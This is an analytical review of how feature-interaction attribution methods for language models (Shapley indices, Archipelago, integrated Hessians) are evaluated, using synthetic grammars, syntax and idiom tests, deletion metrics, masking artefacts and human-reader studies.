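The cleanest check uses a model whose strongest interactions we know in advance. In *Feature Interactions Reveal Linguistic Structure in Language Models*, Jumelet and Zuidema (2023) trained small networks to tell correct strings of symbols from strings with one symbol changed. In one artificial language, the first two symbols must be identical and the rest are random. In another, strings are made of nested round and square brackets, and each opening bracket needs a closing bracket of the same type. The networks reached 100 percent accuracy on new strings, so they must have learned the rules or something equivalent.

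For each symbol, Jumelet and Zuidema ranked its interactions with all the other symbols and recorded the rank of its true partner, from 0 for the weakest to 1 for the strongest. Random scores would give an average rank of about 0.5. The table shows the average rank for several methods and reference inputs.

| Method | Identical symbols, zeros | Identical symbols, correct strings | Identical symbols, faulty strings | Brackets, zeros | Brackets, other bracket type | Brackets, fitting substitutes |
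|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Masking both symbols | 0.49 | 1.00 | 0.53 | 0.68 | 1.00 | 0.96 |
| Archipelago | 0.30 | 0.24 | 1.00 | 0.47 | 0.53 | – |
| Shapley interaction | 0.70 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.56 | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| Shapley-Taylor | 0.83 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.58 | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| Integrated Hessians | 0.81 | 1.00 | 0.31 | 0.59 | 0.84 | – |

No method found the partners reliably when zeros were the reference input. Zeros never occur in either language, so training did not determine how a network should respond to them. With better reference inputs, the two Shapley indices found nearly all the partners in the same networks.

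The best reference input for the brackets swaps each one for the other type facing the same way, as the string "([])" shows. Suppose the output is 1 for a correct string and 0 for a faulty one. Changing one of the outer brackets makes the string faulty, but changing both gives "[[]]", which is correct. The second difference for the outer brackets is therefore 1 − 0 − 0 + 1 = 2. The two opening brackets are not partners, and changing either or both makes the string faulty, so their second difference is 1 − 0 − 0 + 0 = 1.

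That 1 is a real interaction, because one fault is enough to spoil the string and a second makes no difference. The test therefore shows whether a method ranks the strongest interaction first, but not whether it gives zero to pairs that don't interact. Even the change in output from masking both symbols can get a perfect score, although it doesn't measure interaction.

Choosing the swapped brackets also required knowing the rule that the test was supposed to recover. Substitutes that fit the visible symbols did almost as well and didn't require knowing the rule. Jumelet and Zuidema got these substitutes by generating every string in the language up to a certain length, but for ordinary text, another language model would have to supply them.

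Jumelet and Zuidema conclude that Archipelago and integrated Hessians "consistently fail" to find the correct interactions. This is fair for the bracket language, but in the simpler language each method scored 1.00 with one of the reference inputs. Archipelago needed faulty strings as the reference text, probably because it scores a pair by inserting it into that text, and a matching pair can repair a faulty string. So a method that fails with one reference input may succeed with another.

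### Grammar and idioms

No one knows the exact rules that a model trained on ordinary text follows, so researchers have compared its measured interactions with linguistic structure instead. Jumelet and Zuidema tested a version of RoBERTa trained to judge whether sentences are acceptable English. They checked whether each word interacted most with the word it depends on grammatically, as an adjective depends on its noun. The sentences had at most 14 tokens, which let them compute the Shapley indices exactly.

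Masking both words with padding tokens gave the highest average rank, 0.76. The same method scored between 0.49 and 0.52, no better than chance, when substitutes were sampled from a collection of books. Zero embeddings gave the two Shapley indices their best scores, about 0.74 each, although they had done badly on the brackets. Results from small artificial tasks may therefore not carry over to larger models. Jumelet and Zuidema call this the "Attribution Generalisation problem". They add that RoBERTa may use grammatical dependencies less than they expected.

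Distance is another possible explanation for scores above 0.5. Words are usually close to the words they depend on, so a method that always ranked neighbours first would also beat chance. *Using Shapley interactions to understand how models use structure* (Singhvi, Misra and colleagues, 2025) removes this effect by comparing only token pairs that are equally far apart and equally far from the token being predicted. Within each group, it correlates the strength of the Shapley-Taylor interaction with the number of steps between the tokens in the sentence's grammatical tree. A negative correlation means that grammatically close tokens interact more.

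In GPT-2, every significant correlation was negative, between −0.05 and −0.09. In BERT, the significant correlations ranged from −0.09 to 0.04. The paper describes the GPT-2 result as a strong correlation, but even −0.09 accounts for less than 1 percent of the variation in ranks.

In the 2024 version of the study, Singhvi and colleagues reported the opposite result, that BERT's interactions followed syntax more closely than GPT-2's. An earlier abstract, *Shapley Interactions for Complex Feature Attribution*, reported the same. The 2024 and 2025 versions used the same two models and text collection, but the 2024 version cut sentences to 50 tokens and the 2025 version cut them to 20. They also describe different ways of approximating the index. Either change could explain the reversal, and until someone finds out which did, the syntax result is weak evidence about both models.

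The result for idioms is more robust. The 2025 version again found stronger interactions within multiword expressions, this time for both models at all the distances tested. Singhvi and colleagues also compared expressions whose words lose their usual meanings, such as "close call", with expressions whose words keep them, such as "near miss". Words in both kinds often occur together, but those in the first kind interacted more, which suggests that the interactions reflect meaning as well as co-occurrence.

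However, a strong linguistic bond does not always produce a strong interaction. In the 2024 version, BERT's interactions were weaker between pieces of the same word, probably because the remaining pieces make a missing one easy to guess. A low score for a pair that belongs together may therefore be correct. Any test that treats people's expectations as the correct answers has the same problem, including the recall test that Baniecki and colleagues ran on Gemma 3.

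### Predicting outputs and deleting words

Researchers can test measured interactions without knowing the true ones by using them to predict the model's outputs on new masked texts. ProxySPEX, for example, had a higher R² than a plain sum of word effects on all four of its tasks. An improvement like this on new masks shows that the value function is not additive, so the interactions are not just an artifact of the fitting procedure.

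But a surrogate can fit well overall and still get individual interactions wrong, even very large ones. Suppose a surrogate has an R² of 0.90 on random masks, and the missing 10 percent of the variance comes entirely from the interaction between one pair of words. The pair's Fourier coefficient is then √0.1 = 0.32 standard deviations of the output, and its Banzhaf interaction is four times that, or 1.26 standard deviations.

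Deletion tests check whether the words a method selects matter to the model's prediction. Comprehensiveness is the drop in the model's confidence after removing the selected words, and sufficiency is the drop after keeping only those words. A good selection has high comprehensiveness and low sufficiency. Researchers usually average both over selections of different sizes, or plot a deletion curve that shows how the model's output changes as they remove more words.

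For the three spam filters and the message "free prize", the two measures are:

| Filter | Comprehensiveness of both words | Sufficiency of both words | Comprehensiveness of "free" | Sufficiency of "free" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adding | 1 | 0 | ½ | ½ |
| AND | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| OR | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Selecting both words gives a perfect result for every filter, so the test confirms that the pair matters but not that its words interact. Calculating the interaction also requires the single-word columns. In a two-word text, the interaction equals the comprehensiveness of one word plus that word's sufficiency, minus the comprehensiveness of both words together. This gives 0 for the adding filter, +1 for AND and −1 for OR.

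A method can also do well on deletion tests without explaining how words combine. Hase and colleagues compared several methods on six text classification datasets, giving each the same number of model runs. LIME and integrated gradients did not consistently beat random search, which tries random selections of words and keeps the best. The only method that did was a local search that Hase and colleagues designed to optimise the test score directly. It beat the second-best method by up to 5.4 points on sufficiency and 17 points on comprehensiveness. Its success shows that better selections existed, but the selections alone do not show whether their words were redundant, synergistic or independent.

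### "Completely blown away"

Applying several methods to one sentence shows how much the choice of method matters. Tsai and colleagues did this for a film review that ends "I was completely blown away". A BERT classifier gave the review a 99.4 percent probability of being positive. The table shows each method's three largest scores by absolute value.

| Method | Largest | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
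| Faith-Shap | "remember" 0.337 | "blown", "away" 0.293 | "time" 0.281 |
| Shapley-Taylor | "blown", "away" 0.345 | "the", "first" 0.191 | "time", "first" 0.182 |
| Shapley interaction | "blown", "away" 0.318 | "was", "remember" 0.237 | "remember", "blown" −0.180 |
| Integrated Hessians | full stop with full stop 4.759 | "was" with full stop 1.866 | "blown" with itself 1.552 |

All three game-theoretic indices rank "blown" and "away" as the strongest pair. Integrated Hessians ranks punctuation first and "blown" and "away" seventh, with a score of 0.889.

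The methods disagree here partly because they score different units. For the game-theoretic indices, Tsai and colleagues removed whole words, so a full stop could not get its own score. Integrated Hessians was applied to tokens, which include punctuation. It also scores each token's interaction with itself, and these self-interactions contain some of the joint effects between different tokens. If punctuation and self-interactions are left out, all six entries ranked above "blown" and "away" drop out, and that pair ranks first for Integrated Hessians too.

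The high scores for punctuation could still be correct if BERT relies on full stops. Removing the full stops and rerunning the classifier would be a simple check. Some of the method's other scores are harder to believe. It gave the interaction of "the" with itself a score of −31.6 in a review that calls a film an appalling waste of space, but the classifier's probability of 0.2 percent for that review corresponds to log-odds of only −6.2. Either very large scores cancel one another, or the numerical integration was inaccurate.

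The game-theoretic indices also agree less further down their lists. The Shapley-Taylor and Shapley interaction lists for the "blown away" review each contain 15 pairs, but only six pairs appear in both. Those six have the same sign in both lists. The Shapley interaction list includes "was" and "remember" twice, with scores of 0.237 and −0.074. Each word occurs only once in the text, and the index gives each pair one score, so at least one of these entries must be wrong.

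Sampling error may explain some of the differences. Tsai and colleagues used 4,000 model runs for Faith-Shap and Shapley-Taylor. Because the text has only 14 words, they could have computed exact scores with 16,384 runs, about four times as many. The remaining differences would then come from how the indices are defined.

The three indices' agreement on the top pair is reassuring, but they are not independent. All three average second differences in the same classifier's output when words are deleted. If deleting "away" distorts that output because "I was completely blown" is an odd sentence, all three scores will include the distortion.

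### Interactions created by masking

A model may lose confidence when any word is removed from a text. If removing a second word lowers its confidence less than removing the first, every pair of words appears to interact, even "the" and "of", as in the invented example of a model that reacted to any edit of its prompt. This interaction is between the gaps left by the removed words, so it doesn't show that the words interact in the complete text.

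One way to detect this artefact is to measure pairs of unrelated words as controls. If unrelated pairs average 1.0 in a review and "blown" and "away" score 1.1, the score is weak evidence of an interaction specific to the phrase. Control pairs don't reveal artefacts that affect only particular words, though. *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* gives the example "He is a green hand", where "green hand" means a beginner. Masking "green" leaves "He is a [MASK] hand", which could suggest "old hand", an expert, so masking may add a new meaning as well as remove the original one.

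The paper nevertheless states that such a mask removes a word's meaning without producing input unlike the training data. This seems too optimistic. Hase and colleagues describe a BERT model trained to classify the sentiment of single words. If a researcher masks the word, the model receives only a mask token, which never appeared during that training. Its output depends largely on its earlier training, its settings and the random numbers that initialised it. Two models trained on the same data could therefore respond differently, and their interaction scores would differ.

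Masked texts can be strange. In their trolley experiment, Kang and colleagues replaced hidden words with "[UNK]" and told GPT-4o mini to answer only "True" or "False", warning that any other answer would be marked incorrect. The model therefore had to judge texts with about 23 gaps on average and could not reply that they made no sense.

Hase and colleagues accept that a model's outputs on masked text are facts about the model. When replacing words changes a given trained model's confidence, they see no ambiguity about the cause. But they object that people expect an explanation to reflect what the model learned from data, and its responses to unfamiliar gaps may not. An interaction can therefore be a real property of the value function without affecting how the model processes ordinary text.

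Their remedy is to train the model on texts with gaps. For each training text, they add a masked copy that has the same label and keeps between 5 and 50 percent of the tokens. This lowered accuracy by an average of 0.7 percentage points across six datasets but made the models much more robust to masking. The method doubles the number of training inputs, and someone who can only query a finished model cannot use it.

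Training on masked copies may also change the interactions. A copy of "not good" with "not" masked still has the label "negative", so the model may learn to treat "good" beside a gap as less positive. In the earlier example, if the log-odds for "good" alone fell from 2 to 1 and the other values, including the one for the complete phrase, stayed the same, the interaction would shrink from −3 to −2.

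Other remedies have different costs:

- Filling gaps with plausible words keeps the text natural, but can make correlated words look redundant, as with "Hong" and "Kong". Some researchers also object in principle, because removing a word should break its connection to the remaining words, and a substitute chosen to fit them preserves it.
- Retraining the model on data without the selected words makes their absence normal. But this evaluates a large set of explanations at once and cannot check a single prompt.
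- Training a separate model to evaluate explanations on masked text leaves the original model alone, but the evaluator may not behave like the original.

The easiest way to check an interaction between a single pair of words in a trained model is to repeat the measurement with several kinds of masking. If the interaction keeps its sign when the words are deleted, replaced with a neutral placeholder, and replaced with a few natural substitutes, it is unlikely to be an artifact of one masking method. If it disappears, the result is harder to interpret, because the bracket experiment shows that a poor reference input can also hide a real interaction.

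### What readers make of the scores

Even accurate scores are of little use if people misread them. Jacovi, Schuff and colleagues (2023), in *Neighboring Words Affect Human Interpretation of Saliency Explanations*, showed 100 people sentences from Wikipedia in which each word's colour supposedly indicated its importance to a fact-checking model. Each participant saw 150 sentences and rated the importance of one word in each from 1 to 7. The colours were random for 64 participants and showed Shapley values for the other 36.

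If people read the colours as intended, their importance rating for "York" in "New York" should depend only on the colour of "York". A word's own colour was by far the strongest predictor of its rating, but neighbouring colours also mattered. With random colours, a strongly coloured word on the left made a moderately coloured word seem more important if the two formed a common phrase. If the neighbouring words were unrelated, a strongly coloured one made the other seem less important.

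The evidence for these effects is uneven. Three of the four types of neighbour tested with random colours had a significant effect, with p-values of 0.002 for unrelated words on the left, 0.038 for words within a phrase and 0.049 for the third type. Only the first would remain significant after a standard correction for making four tests. In the experiment with Shapley values, the phrase effects came from neighbours on the right instead of the left.

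The study still suggests that readers do not treat word scores as independent numbers. Jacovi and colleagues question whether researchers should keep presenting explanations word by word. But they did not show readers interaction scores, so their results do not establish that readers would find them easier to understand.

Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, compares explanations made of single tokens, pairs of tokens and pairs of longer spans. The comparison comes from *Evaluating Input Feature Explanations through a Unified Diagnostic Evaluation Framework* (2024). In a fact-checking example about where the Rodney King riots took place, a single-token explanation might highlight "California" and "USA", and a token pair might link the two. A span pair can link "the most populous county in the USA" to "Los Angeles County", which is much closer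 to how a person would explain the match.

The framework rates each type on four properties: faithfulness, agreement with human annotations, simulatability (how well the explanation helps predict the model's output) and complexity. Span pairs performed best on most of them. However, Sun found a trade-off for span pairs between comprehensiveness and agreement with human annotations. The spans whose removal most affects the model are not always the ones people consider relevant.

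This favours span interactions as a format, but the comparison is automated, so it doesn't show that they helped anyone understand a model. There is also little earlier evidence from people. In Singh and colleagues' test with eleven students, for instance, trees of phrases were not significantly better than plain phrase scores.

Another part of Sun's thesis offers indirect evidence of a benefit. It describes CLUE, a method that uses span interactions to guide a model in explaining its own uncertainty about a claim, including where the evidence agrees or conflicts. Human evaluators generally found these explanations more helpful and less redundant. But they read prose rather than interaction scores, and their helpfulness ratings don't show whether the explanations lead to better decisions.

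A more direct study could give one group of readers single-word scores and another group the same scores plus the largest interactions. Both groups would then predict how the output changes when a particular word is removed. The AND and OR filters would be an easy first test, since their Shapley values are identical. Longer prompts would be harder, because readers would have to combine several interactions.
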